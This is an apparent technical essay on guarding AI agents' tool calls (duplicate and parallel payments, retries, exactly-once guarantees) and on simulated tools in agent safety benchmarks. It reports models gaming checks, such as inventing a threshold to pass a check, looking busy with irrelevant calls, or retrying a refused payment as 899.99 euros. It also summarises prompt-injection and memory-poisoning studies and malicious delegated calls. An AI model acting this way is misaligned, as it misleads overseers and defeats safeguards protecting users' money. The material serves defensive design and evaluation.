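| Same payment, fields in another order | misses it | refuses | refuses or returns the receipt |
| `get_balance` every minute | wrongly refuses | wrongly refuses | allows, if reads need no identifier |
| Second instalment of 450 euros | wrongly refuses | wrongly refuses | allows |
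| Same email in other words | misses it | misses it | refuses, if the user approved one email |

The harness has to create the identifiers. If the model could invent them and mistakenly tried again under a new one, the second attempt would count as a new payment. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a model inventing a value to satisfy a check. The research agent had to state a numerical threshold at which a hypothesis would count as refuted. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up a gap of 20 years, which passed the check.

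OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the application already knows. So `pay_invoice` could take only the operation identifier, and the harness would add the invoice number and amount, which the assistant could then no longer mistype. But unless the developer also changes the real tool, the test would use a different tool from the one users have. Operation identifiers also block reasonable actions that nobody foresaw. For example, if the supplier adds a late fee of 20 euros, the assistant has to ask the user before it can pay.

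For reads, the harness can use a looser rule that stops loops but tolerates some waiting. The research agent counts a turn as a repeat only if the model's text, tool names and arguments are identical to the previous turn's and nothing in the project has changed. It warns the model at three repeats and ends the run at six. If the wording differs but the project still hasn't changed, it only issues a notice every fifteen turns, because the agent may be reading or waiting for a long computation. As described, this rule would still end the run of an assistant that kept polling `get_balance` with identical wording. A waiting tool that pauses for a set time and then returns the balance would avoid most of these repeated calls.

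### Two payments in one reply

Suppose the inbox also contains INV-18, for 1,200 euros, and the assistant asks to pay both invoices in the same reply. The balance of 2,000 euros covers either payment alone, but together they come to 2,100.

Let *B* be the balance and *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ the amounts in the batch. A harness that checks every call before running any of them tests only whether each *a*ᵢ ≤ *B*. To prevent an overdraft, it must check that *a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*. Here 900 and 1,200 are each within the balance, but their sum exceeds it.

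Running the calls at the same time can also defeat the payment tool's own balance check. Both calls may read a balance of 2,000 euros before either writes a new one. One call then pays out 900 euros and writes a balance of 1,100, while the other pays out 1,200 and writes 800. The account shows whichever figure was written last, although 2,100 euros have left it. Comparing the balance with the sink would expose this fault.

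Providers let developers choose how to run multiple calls from one reply. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* allows the harness to run them all at once, one after another or in any combination. It recommends running calls in parallel mainly when they are independent and read-only.

| Batch rule | What happens to the two payments | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check both, then run both | the firm pays 2,100 euros or the tools disagree about the balance | overspending |
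| Refuse the whole batch | the firm pays neither until the model asks again | harmless batches need another reply too |
| Run the first call only | the firm pays 900 euros; the model can reconsider the other payment | the first call may make sense only with the second |
| Run in order, with a fresh check each time | the firm pays 900 euros; the harness refuses 1,200 because 1,100 remain | the order of the calls decides who gets paid |
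| Run only reads in parallel | depends on the rule for payments | the harness must know which tools only read |

If the harness checks again before each payment, the *k*-th payment passes only if *a*ₖ is no more than *B* minus the payments already made. If the assistant had written the calls in reverse order, the firm would have paid INV-18 and had 800 euros left, too little for INV-17. If the choice of supplier matters, the harness should refuse the whole batch and let the assistant ask the user. The count in step 5 should then include every call in the reply, even those that fail an earlier step. Otherwise, a batch of two calls with one misspelled tool name would pass as a single call.

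The harness also needs a rule for calls that come after a failed one. A third call in the same reply might email the accountant that both invoices are paid, which would be false if either payment had failed. For its computer and browser tools, Anthropic requires harnesses to run calls in order and stop at the first failure. This rule is sensible for payments too. Continuing after a failure could save a reply when the remaining calls are independent, but the harness can't reliably tell whether they are.

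Reads are better suited to running in parallel, and Joshi lets them start before the model has finished its reply, once their arguments are complete. Calls that write or need approval wait until the reply is finished. If the connection breaks and the harness discards the reply, it may have to repeat a read, which takes a little time. But a payment started early would already have left the account, and the model might request it again in its second attempt at the reply.

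The developer should decide which tools count as reads, because a server's hints may be wrong. Even a tool that only reads can give different answers depending on when it runs. If `get_balance` is in the same batch as a payment, it may return 2,000 euros before the payment or 1,100 euros after it. The harness should therefore finish the earlier reads, then complete the payment, then start the later reads.

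### What provider settings guarantee

Model providers offer settings that prevent some bad calls before they reach the harness. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` on a tool guarantees that the arguments match the schema and that the tool's name is valid. As the model writes a call in small pieces of text called tokens, strict mode allows only tokens that can continue a valid call. If the schema requires a whole number of passengers, for example, the model can write 2 but not "two".

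OpenAI's strict mode gives a similar guarantee for arguments, but the schema has to forbid extra fields and mark every field as required, with `null` as a possible value for optional ones. If the developer asks for strict mode and the schema doesn't meet these requirements, OpenAI rejects the request. If the developer leaves the setting out, the newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions interface uses best effort by default. When a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes more than one call in a reply, OpenAI turns strict mode off for those calls. According to an OpenAI help page, the guarantee applies only to supported models and settings.

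The harness should validate calls to a payment tool even in strict mode, which Anthropic presents as removing the need to validate and retry calls. Both companies support only part of the standard schema language, so the harness may have to enforce a rule such as a minimum amount. Strict mode also can't complete a call that was cut off, and it doesn't protect against a call planted in the stored history. Without strict mode, models may also produce values outside a list of permitted ones. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* suggests shortening the list or adding examples to address this.

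To prevent parallel calls, a developer using OpenAI's API can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits each reply to at most one call. OpenAI recommends this for one version of its GPT-4.1 nano model, which sometimes called the same tool several times in one reply. Anthropic's equivalent is `disable_parallel_tool_use`. With the usual automatic tool choice, it allows at most one call per reply. If the developer also forces the model to use a tool, the model makes exactly one call, but several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't support forced tool use. The developer has to include the setting in the request that produces the calls, because adding it later doesn't affect calls the model has already made.

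These switches solve the problem of the two payments in one reply, because the assistant sees the result of the first before it asks for the second. They don't stop it from paying INV-17 in one reply and again in the next. Calls that could have shared a reply now each need their own. Step 5 is still useful as a safeguard in case somebody removes the setting.

According to Anthropic, Claude makes fewer parallel calls later in a conversation if the harness returns each result in a separate message. Rejecting every batch of parallel calls might have a similar effect, so developers who want to observe batches may see fewer with this check switched on than the model would otherwise produce.

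### Limits on the whole run

Valid, distinct calls can still add up to more than the developer intended. A limit on the number of calls stops an assistant that keeps finding new invoices to pay, but it can also stop the assistant halfway through a legitimate month-end run of sixty invoices. Joshi's harness allows about 100 steps, each with one request to the model and the tool runs that follow. Separate limits would work better for the office assistant, allowing many reads, few payments and a maximum total in euros.

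UK AISI's *Running Evals* lists Inspect limits on time, messages, tokens and cost, but not on the number of tool calls. The message limit caps the number of messages in the conversation, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*. Since one message can contain five payment calls, an assistant limited to 20 messages can make more than 20 payments. A developer who needs to limit tool calls can count them in the harness or in the tool.

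Inspect can limit working time, which is meant to exclude time lost to retries. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* warns that this measure can undercount and advises developers always to set a clock-time limit as well. Its example combines a 10-minute limit on working time with a 30-minute limit on clock time.

It also matters whether a limit ends one agent or the whole test case. UK AISI's *Changelog* for October 2026 records a fix for agents that run inside a sandbox and reach Inspect through a connecting program. When such an agent reaches its own limit, Inspect now ends only that agent.

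### Return an error, repair the call or end the run

For most bad calls, the harness should return an error that the model can act on. Anthropic's format marks the result as an error and adds a short explanation. For the second payment in a batch, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_09",
  "is_error": true,
  "content": "Not executed: only one payment per reply. The balance is now 1,100 euros."
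}
```

Joshi sorts the ways a call can end into 13 classes, each with its own message to the model. For payments, the most important difference is between a call that did not run, which the assistant can correct and retry, and one whose outcome is unknown, which requires the assistant to check the account before doing anything else. Joshi also wants every refusal to name what refused the call, because a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround. For the same reason, the research agent's error messages must include something it can do next.

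An informative error can still lead the model to change whatever caused the rejection. If the harness refuses a payment as a duplicate, the model might change the amount from 900 to 899.99 euros and try again. An operation identifier would stop this attempt because the new amount would not match the approved one. Joshi leaves open how often models retry a refused action in another form.

Repairing the call saves a reply, but Joshi allows it only when the call has exactly one possible reading. The harness can turn the text `"900"` into the number 900. It shouldn't repair `"1.200"`, which means 1,200 in Germany and 1.2 in Britain. It also shouldn't fill in a missing amount, even if the invoice shows 900 euros, because the firm might have agreed to pay only part of it. Joshi tested his repairs with scripted replies, and his runs with a real model triggered none, so he has no evidence of how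 often they help. In a test, the harness should log every repair, or the developer won't learn that the model writes malformed calls.

Ending the run is appropriate when the harness finds a forged call or the sink stops recording, but it is a drastic response to ordinary mistakes. *Research-Native by Construction* describes an earlier check layer that stopped runs, 87% of which never recovered. It also mentions a rule that ended any run with fewer than five citations of a certain type. The rule stopped a sound short paper that had three, and a weak paper could pass by scattering five through the text.

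Errors need a limit too, since refused calls don't use up `calls_left`. Joshi requires a stated limit on how many times each guard can act. For most models, his harness retries at most twice after an empty reply. It first warns about a repeated tool call, then stops it. He found no evidence on how many refusals should end a run.

Retry limits in separate layers can also multiply. In one of Joshi's tests, a simulated provider always reported that it was overloaded. The part of the harness that sends requests tried three times in each of six rounds, making 18 requests, while the count shown to the user never went above two. Repeated requests to an overloaded model are mostly a nuisance, but if a payment tool's network code, the harness and the model each tried a payment three times, the bank could receive 27 requests. Only one layer should retry payments, and it should use the same operation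 identifier each time.

Finally, the developer should test the check with a scripted model that sends one bad call for each step, including a repeated payment and the batch of 900 and 1,200 euros. After each refusal, the sink should contain no new entry and the model should receive exactly one result for the call. The script should also send an ordinary payment, a series of balance checks and a second instalment, because a check that refused everything would pass the other tests.

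## What theory says a check on calls can guarantee

If the bank's reply to a payment goes missing, the harness's operation record stays at "started" and the check blocks another attempt. This prevents a second payment, but the record doesn't show whether the supplier received the money. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, analyse what a harness can and can't achieve in such cases if it can't observe what happens inside its tools.

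### What happened and what the harness observed

Their model describes a run as a history of two kinds of event. Some happen in the world, such as the bank moving 900 euros. Others are the harness's observations, which mark an attempt as confirmed, failed or unknown. "Unknown" means that the harness has not established whether the payment took place.

In the model, two calls to `pay_invoice` for INV-17 are two attempts at one logical operation. Operations belong to a workflow, which here is the task of paying the supplier and sending an email about it. The harness ends a workflow either by committing it, which asserts that the required operations took effect, or by aborting it. The effects that remain must match how the workflow ended, so INV-17 must be paid once if the harness commits and not at all if it aborts.

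A lost confirmation looks like this:

```
attempt 1 at paying INV-17
the bank pays 900 euros
the harness observes: unknown
```

If the request had never reached the bank, the second line would be missing, but the harness would have observed exactly the same thing.

### A payment whose confirmation goes missing

The account held 2,000 euros before the call. The harness can now retry, treat the payment as successful, request a refund or wait. For simplicity, we assume that refunds arrive on request, without anyone checking the original payment.

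| Choice | If the bank paid | If the bank did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | the supplier gets 900 euros twice; 200 remain | the supplier gets 900 euros once; 1,100 remain |
| Assume success and finish | correct; 1,100 remain | the harness reports success but the supplier is unpaid; 2,000 remain |
| Refund and abandon the task | the money comes back; 2,000 remain | the firm receives 900 euros it never paid; 2,900 remain |
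| Wait | the supplier is paid but the task stays open | the supplier is unpaid and the task stays open |

In the history above the bank did pay, so assuming success would have been right and retrying would have cost the firm 900 euros. But the harness receives the same information in both columns, so any fixed rule makes it act the same way in both. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines a computer as knowing a fact only if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the information the computer has. By this definition, the harness doesn't know whether the bank paid.

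Choosing at random doesn't help either. Let *p* be the probability that the bank paid. If the harness retries with probability *q* and otherwise assumes success, it chooses wrongly with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, this is above zero whatever *q* is. With a good estimate of *p*, the developer can tell which mistake is less likely, but can't rule out both.

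Trofimov and Novikov treat a refund as a violation if the harness issues it before confirming that the bank made the original payment, even if the bank turns out to have paid. A refund tool that looks up the original payment and returns money only if it finds one would be acceptable.

Reading the balance before retrying doesn't always prevent a double payment. If nobody else uses the account, a balance of 1,100 euros shows that the payment went through, but with a balance of 2,000 the request may still be on its way. Limbo, the benchmark in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), includes late effects of this kind. In one version, the delay ranges from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. With the benchmark's distribution, ln 12 / ln 180, or about 48%, of these late effects would still be outstanding ten minutes after the request. A harness that read the balance then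 and retried would pay twice in all of those cases. The benchmark's designers chose the delays, so the figure doesn't show how slow real banks are.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, propose a stricter rule. The harness keeps a list of every state of the world that fits the evidence, and it takes an action only if the action adds no violation in any of them, however unlikely some of them are. For INV-17 the list starts with three states:

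1. The bank has paid.
2. The bank has not paid, and no request is pending.
3. The bank has not paid, and the request is still pending.

An up-to-date balance of 2,000 euros rules out state 1. Retrying is safe in state 2 but not in state 3, so the harness has to wait. If the bank guarantees that it settles every request within an hour, a balance of 2,000 euros after that hour leaves only state 2, and the harness can retry. Without such a guarantee, the harness can never rule out state 3, and a person has to take over. The method also depends on someone correctly listing what the bank might do. Zhu and colleagues give their program that list in advance.

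### Eight anomalies

A lost confirmation can lead to the first three anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. The other five can occur even if every call returns a clear answer.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would exclude it in general |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | one operation takes effect twice | recognition of repeated attempts at the same operation |
| Missing effect | the harness commits, but a required effect never occurred | a reliable answer about the outcome; for several effects, tools that can commit jointly |
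| Orphaned compensation | the harness reverses an operation without knowing whether it happened | settling the outcome before reversing |
| Uncompensated residue | an effect survives after the harness aborts the task | preventing the effect or safely neutralizing it |
| Premature effect | an effect that may not survive occurs before the task is settled | a preview without side effects, or a way to hold the effect back |
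| Contaminated speculation | a committed effect depends on another that does not survive | tracking of dependencies and control over when to commit |
| Conflicting effects | independent runs change the same resource, and the uncontrolled order matters | coordination at the shared resource |
| Phantom compensation | the harness withdraws an effect, but an outsider's reaction to it remains | control over who can see the effect and when |

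Trofimov and Novikov illustrate residue with an agent that has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A check could have added up the prices first if the tools could quote prices without booking anything.

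Contaminated speculation requires two lines of work. For example, an agent may provisionally reserve a meeting room in one line and send invitations naming that room in the other. If the agent then drops the first line and releases the room, the invitations are wrong. Being able to recall the invitations would not prevent the confusion.

Whether an early effect counts as a mistake depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. If the developer accepts that an effect can be repaired later, the agent may act early. An agent that negotiates a price often has to act early, because it can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

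The standard hints in the Model Context Protocol can't fully express any of the properties in the last column, even when developers fill them in carefully. For example, a server can declare that repeating `pay_invoice` is safe, but the hint doesn't include an operation identifier to use when repeating the call. Trofimov and Novikov also surveyed how published tools use these hints.

The catalogue leaves out several problems that matter to developers, including paying the wrong invoice, security violations, tools with false declarations and tasks that never finish. A harness could avoid all eight anomalies by refusing every payment and never reporting one as made. Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that their categories cover every loss of control the model can represent, but they haven't proved it.

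### Undoing a task step by step

Several entries in the catalogue involve compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed this idea for database transactions that take hours or days. A saga splits such a transaction into steps *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ and gives each step that may need undoing a compensating step *C*ᵢ. The database system then guarantees one of two sequences:

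*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1,

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Either the whole task succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensation need not restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, cancelling a seat means subtracting one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would erase bookings other customers made in the meantime.

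For the office assistant, *T*₁ might pay INV-17 and *T*₂ might email the supplier about it. If the email fails permanently, *C*₁ requests a refund. The harness can follow the second sequence only if *j*, the number of steps that took effect, is known. If the bank's confirmation is lost, *j* could be 0 or 1, and a refund is right only if it is 1. Trofimov and Novikov note that in classical transaction systems this doubt is temporary, because the participants run a recovery protocol that resolves it. An outside bank may not offer such a protocol. The refund request can also time out, leaving the harness with two unknown outcomes.

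### Four limits when the tool's internals are hidden

Trofimov and Novikov identify four points where calling a tool from outside isn't enough. They present these points as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

The most important limit for payments applies to tools that give no authoritative outcome. After an ambiguous call to such a tool, no harness can both finish the task and rule out duplicates, missing payments, mistaken refunds and residue. The tool has to offer a lasting confirmation, a way to query the outcome, or a repeat call that returns the original result. An experimental feature of the Model Context Protocol gives the harness a reference number for checking on a long-running call. That helps, but the reply containing the reference number can also be lost, leaving the harness uncertain about the request that started the call.

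More confirmations can achieve little here, as a classic puzzle called the coordinated attack problem shows. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough to coordinate the attack. With no messages, the second general doesn't know about the plan. Suppose that *k* messages are too few but *k* + 1 suffice. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together, the other general has to attack even if it didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and *k* would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

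The harness has an easier problem than the generals because it only needs to determine what the bank did, and receiving one confirmation is enough. But on an unreliable connection, no confirmation is guaranteed to arrive before a deadline. This limit has the firmest support of the four because the comparison of the two columns above is close to a proof.

Another limit is that a call check can't prevent conflicts with another harness's calls, even when nobody can reverse the actions. Suppose two assistants in separate harnesses make payments of 900 and 1,200 euros from the same account. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. With 2,000 euros in the account, these payments don't commute, because the bank rejects whichever comes second. With 2,100 euros, both would go through in either order, so they would commute. If the wrong supplier gets paid and won't return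 the money, neither harness has a general way to repair the result. Each call check controls only its own harness's calls, so preventing the conflict requires something both harnesses share, such as a common payment queue.

Compensation also can't undo the reactions of outsiders, because it only covers effects that the firm itself controls. The assistant might email the supplier that the invoice is paid, and the supplier might ship the goods. If the payment then turns out to have failed, the assistant can send a correction, but the goods have already left. The harness can prevent this by holding the email until the bank confirms the payment.

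Finally, a harness can't release several irreversible effects on different tools as a unit. If it crashes between paying the supplier and sending the email, the supplier gets only the money or only the notice, depending on which went first. Databases avoid this by committing only once every participant has prepared, meaning it has guaranteed that it can complete its part. The bank and the mail service would both need to support such a procedure. According to Trofimov and Novikov, Atomix, a system that holds back agents' effects, has the same limit when it releases them.

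### What refusing the second call achieves

Let *n* be the number of times the bank pays INV-17. The user wants *n* = 1. A check that runs `pay_invoice` no more than once is meant to keep *n* ≤ 1, which programmers call at-most-once execution. It prevents the duplicate, but if the first request never reached the bank, the invoice goes unpaid (*n* = 0). Retrying until a confirmation arrives gives *n* ≥ 1, or at-least-once execution, as long as the bank eventually answers, but the bank may then pay the invoice more than once.

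The check alone can't guarantee even *n* ≤ 1, because it counts calls, not payments. The network may deliver one request twice, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* lists this among the problems an agent can't resolve by reading the account afterwards.

Birrell and Nelson (1984), in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, faced the same gap when they built a system for calling a procedure on another computer. They guaranteed that if a call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call ended in an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". To eliminate duplicates, every request carried an identifier, and the receiving computer recorded the latest one from each caller. It could discard this record after a period without calls, for example five minutes.

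The receiver's record of past operations makes it safe to retry. If the harness repeats the payment with the same operation identifier until it gets an answer, *n* is at least 1. If the bank also recognises the identifier and returns the original receipt instead of paying again, *n* is at most 1, so the payment happens exactly once. Zhu and colleagues point out that the harness's own records can't replace the bank's, because the harness can't make the bank keep any. In *UndoBench* (2026), simple retries caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials, and idempotent operations eliminated the duplicates where the service supported them.

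A developer therefore needs to check what a vendor means by "exactly-once" handling. Trofimov, Kuralenok and colleagues (2019), in *Delivery, consistency, and determinism*, complain that the term has no formal definition even in stream processing, where it is common. For a payment, the developer needs to know how long the bank stores the identifier and whether the guarantee covers the transfer of money or only the delivery of the message.

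Leaving every payment tool off the list gives a much firmer guarantee than refusing a second call. This applies the principle of least privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out for computer systems in general: a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. An assistant that summarizes the inbox needs no payment tool. One that has to pay invoices should, by the same principle, have a tool that can pay only approved invoices, but this doesn't help when a confirmation is lost.

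### Which problems disappear in memory

In the simulated office, the adapter and the harness run in the same program, so no message between them can go missing. Halpern and Moses observe that when processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, anything one of them knows, the others know too. Trofimov and Novikov note that people who build both an agent and its tools can declare the tools' properties as part of the design.

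As a result, the harness never has to act on an unknown outcome. Most of the other problems disappear too. If the task fails halfway, the test program can restore an earlier copy of `world`, which undoes the payment and the email together. The email stays in the sink, so no supplier reacts to it. Conflicts over the account can't occur if a single assistant makes its calls one after another, but they can if two assistants share the same simulated office.

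The tests still catch the assistant's own mistakes. But a harness that retried after every timeout would pass all these tests, because no timeout would occur. With the real bank, the harness would pay twice the first time a confirmation was lost.

The developer can put some of the uncertainty back by making the adapter fail on purpose:

```
unreliable_pay_invoice(world, invoice_id, amount_eur):
    fault = next entry in this run's list of faults
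    if fault == "request lost":
        raise timeout
    result = pay_invoice(world, invoice_id, amount_eur)
    if fault == "reply lost":
        raise timeout
    return result
```

Both faults must produce the same error so that the harness can't distinguish them. The harness must also choose its next step without reading `world` or the sink directly, although the test program reads both afterwards. Zhu and colleagues hide the true record from their recovery program in the same way. With the "reply lost" fault, the harness that always retries now leaves two payments in the sink and 200 euros in the account. A third fault could delay the payment until after the assistant has checked the balance.

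These tests show only how the harness handles faults the developer has thought of, with a bank that behaves as the developer expects. If the developer's adapter keeps operation identifiers for a week but the real bank deletes them after a day, the harness will pass the test, but a retry on the second day may pay INV-17 again.

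## Experiments with simulated tools, and how faithful the tools are

A simulated bank can differ from the real one, and how much that matters depends on what the experiment measures and how the simulated tool produces its replies. Researchers use three main kinds of simulated tool, which would respond differently if the office assistant tried to pay 9,000 euros from an account holding 2,000.

| Kind of tool | Reply to the payment of 9,000 euros | What an experiment can show | Main weakness |
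|---|---|---|---|
| Coded state that changes by fixed rules | "insufficient funds", every time | what the agent changed, and in what order | somebody has to code every service |
| Replies invented by a language model | probably a refusal, if the model keeps track of the balance | how agents behave with tools nobody has coded | the replies may contradict each other |
| Canned success | "paid" | whether the agent attempts the payment | everything the agent does next rests on a false reply |

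### Coded state

Four benchmarks from 2024 established the usual design for simulated tools whose state is kept in code. In τ-bench, an agent serves airline and retail customers played by a language model, and the test program compares the final database with the one correct handling would have produced. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in the data its simulated tools return, then checks separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, including email and payments, and also checks for changes the task didn't call for. In ToolSandbox, the tools depend on each other, so an agent may have to turn on a phone's mobile connection before it can send a message. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object in *MCP-Persona* that τ-bench's tools are synthetic and may behave quite differently from real systems.

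ForesightSafety-SAGE is one of several safety studies from 2026 that use the same basic design. Jia and colleagues had experts write seven scenarios for each of 16 types of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.4 then wrote 100 more per type, of which the researchers kept 60. They ran agents through these scenarios 25,728 times. On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe, but the rate exceeded 70% for several models. Agents did especially badly when they saw misleading material or had to keep to a goal over many steps.

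GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, played the user who pressed the agent to misbehave, and served as the main judge. If it is wrong about how a building-permit office works, the scenario, the tools and the verdict will all contain the same mistake. Jia and colleagues checked the verdicts with three other models and some human reviewers, but agreement about a verdict doesn't show that a real permit system would have accepted the call. One of their measures needs no judge, because the simulated environment records every call to a forbidden tool.

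HarnessRisk shows that tests with a faithful simulated tool can still mislead if the harness around the agent differs from the one in live use. Bai and colleagues tested six models in three harnesses, in 14 combinations with 384 runs each. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded about as often in OpenClaw, at 54.0%, but roughly three times as often as those on GLM-5.2 in the other two harnesses. A developer who tests the office assistant in one harness and releases it in another could therefore pick the wrong model, even if the simulated bank closely imitates the real one.

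*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest argument for keeping track of state, because it measures harmful answers separately from harmful changes to data. The benchmark has 600 cases in six families of attack, such as instructions planted in a document or false entries in the agent's memory. In the text version, a model reads a description of its tools and answers, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the answer goes along with the attacker. In the sandbox version, the model can call tools that act on simulated files, emails, databases and memory, and code compares their contents before and after the run.

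Tian and colleagues tested five models under four sets of safety instructions, which gave 12,000 pairs of a text answer and a matching sandbox run. They found harmful changes in 347 sandbox runs, and in 291 of those cases the judge had passed the matching text answer. The judge passed most answers, failing only 1,834 of the 12,000, or about 15%. Assuming the matched analysis used the same verdicts, about 294 of the 347 harmful runs would have had a passing answer if the verdicts were unrelated to what happened in the sandbox. The actual count of 291 is close to that, so a passing text answer was almost no help in predicting whether the model would do harm with tools.

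These figures show that a developer can't replace the sandbox with a test that only asks the model what it would do. The assistant might describe exactly how to handle a forged invoice and still pay one when it has `pay_invoice` available. The two versions are separate runs, though, so the figures don't show that 291 agents wrote a safe answer while doing something harmful.

### Replies invented by a language model

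Coding a simulated bank, mail service and calendar takes time, and an agent in live use may have hundreds of tools. ToolEmu, published by Ruan and colleagues in 2023, avoided this work by using a language model to simulate the tools. The model received a tool's description and the agent's call and generated a plausible result. Ruan and colleagues could then test agents on 144 cases with 36 toolkits, many for services that would have been risky or laborious to set up.

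Even the safest agent tested with ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be realistic, so nearly a third were doubtful. That is tolerable if a person checks each failure, but a problem if the developer wants a failure rate. The 68.8% also covers only the failures ToolEmu found, not the real dangers its invented replies concealed, for instance by returning an error where the real tool would have deleted a file.

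Newer systems apply the idea to larger collections of tools. The Strands Agents toolkit has a component of this kind called ToolSimulator. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a test environment in which a language model simulates 281 tools from a company's live catalogue. The real tools were unsuitable because they limit the number of requests, could change customers' data and often have no separate test version. Fixed replies were also unsuitable because the right reply depends on the customer's situation and on what has already happened in the conversation.

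Some developers use invented replies outside testing. *GTM* (2025) presents a model trained to imitate tools, so that agents can practise without calling real ones. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent rehearses its calls on simulated tools, then uses the successful plan to guide its calls to the real ones. A mistake in the simulation matters more here, because the agent may carry it into live use.

The main difficulty is keeping the simulated replies consistent. After the assistant pays 900 euros, the model simulating the bank has to report a remaining balance of 1,100, and nothing in a language model guarantees that it will. *EnvSimBench* (2026) therefore tests the simulator instead of the agent, giving it a state and a call and asking it to predict both the new state and the reply.

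*SynthTools* (2025) compared a simulator of this type with 20 coded tools from an existing benchmark. Given the same starting state, the simulator matched the tools' results in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most mismatches occurred because the simulator and the coded tool checked for errors in a different order. If a call lacks both a valid login and a required argument, one may return an error about the login and the other about the argument. But the coded tools were themselves simulations with simple rules, so the result shows that a language model can imitate a small program, which is easier than imitating a real bank's software.

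*MIRAGE* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a similar task, in which a language model stood in for ordinary software components that receive requests from other components, not from agents. When the model could read the source code of the component it replaced, the caller saw the values it should have seen in 93% of test scenarios. Without the source code, this fell to 18%. The developer of the office assistant doesn't have the bank's source code. However, 18% probably understates how useful the simulation would be for a safety test, which can work even if an invented receipt number doesn't match the real one. An invented rule about who may approve a payment could make the test misleading.

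### Canned replies

A simulated tool that reports success for every call takes only a line or two of code. It is good enough for an experiment that counts attempted calls, because the model makes each call before the tool replies to it.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, use simulated tools to count the tasks in which a model makes a malicious call. They give a harmful task to one model, the principal, which can pass it to a second copy of itself, the subordinate. The subordinate has eight tools, four of them relevant to the task. Out of 49 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 made a malicious call in 32, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 17 each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

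Ying and colleagues conclude that outside the sandbox these models would carry out malicious actions on a third to two thirds of such tasks. The models would certainly send the requests, but whether harm followed would depend on logins, permissions and limits in the real services. A canned success can also lead the agent further than it would otherwise get. If the first step of a fraud appears to work, the agent goes on to the second, where a real refusal might have stopped it or made it look for another way. With canned replies, the first harmful call is therefore better evidence of what the agent would do outside the sandbox than the calls after it.

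Even a crude tool shows behavior that a text-only test would miss. GPT-5, as subordinate, fully complied in 24 of the 49 tasks according to the judge, but made malicious calls in only 17. In many tasks it called irrelevant tools, which Ying and colleagues interpret as a way of looking busy without advancing the harmful goal. GPT-5's text made it look more dangerous than its calls did, whereas in SafeClawBench harmless text often accompanied harmful changes.

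### The same agents in simulation and in live use

One way to test a simulated tool is to run the same agent on the simulated and real versions and compare the results. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because people use simulated tools to avoid running the real ones. Of 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 34 use simplified sandboxes, and only 5 use containers or live systems. The most informative comparisons come from companies that already have an agent or model in use.

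Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared four versions of a customer-service agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank. The agent answers questions about bank card delivery and can order replacements. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones, in which language models played the customers and simulated tools answered the agent's calls. A model scored both sets on five points, such as whether the agent checked the delivery data and whether it failed to reissue a card.

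The average scores of the four versions correlated highly between simulation and live use. The simulator, a product called Snowglobe, plans each conversation in advance and keeps the tools' replies consistent. A simpler set-up, in which one model improvised the customer's messages and another improvised the tools' replies, reproduced the order of the versions less well. But the study compared only four versions, and a random ranking of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. Two of the researchers also work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

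Alcobaça and colleagues claim only that their simulation tests how the agent uses a tool's replies in a conversation, not that it reproduces the bank's own systems. They used it to choose candidates for live trials. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings, they tried the chosen model on real customers, and the share of sessions that ended without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points. This shows that the simulation picked a good candidate, but they didn't try the rejected candidates on customers, so one of those might have done better.

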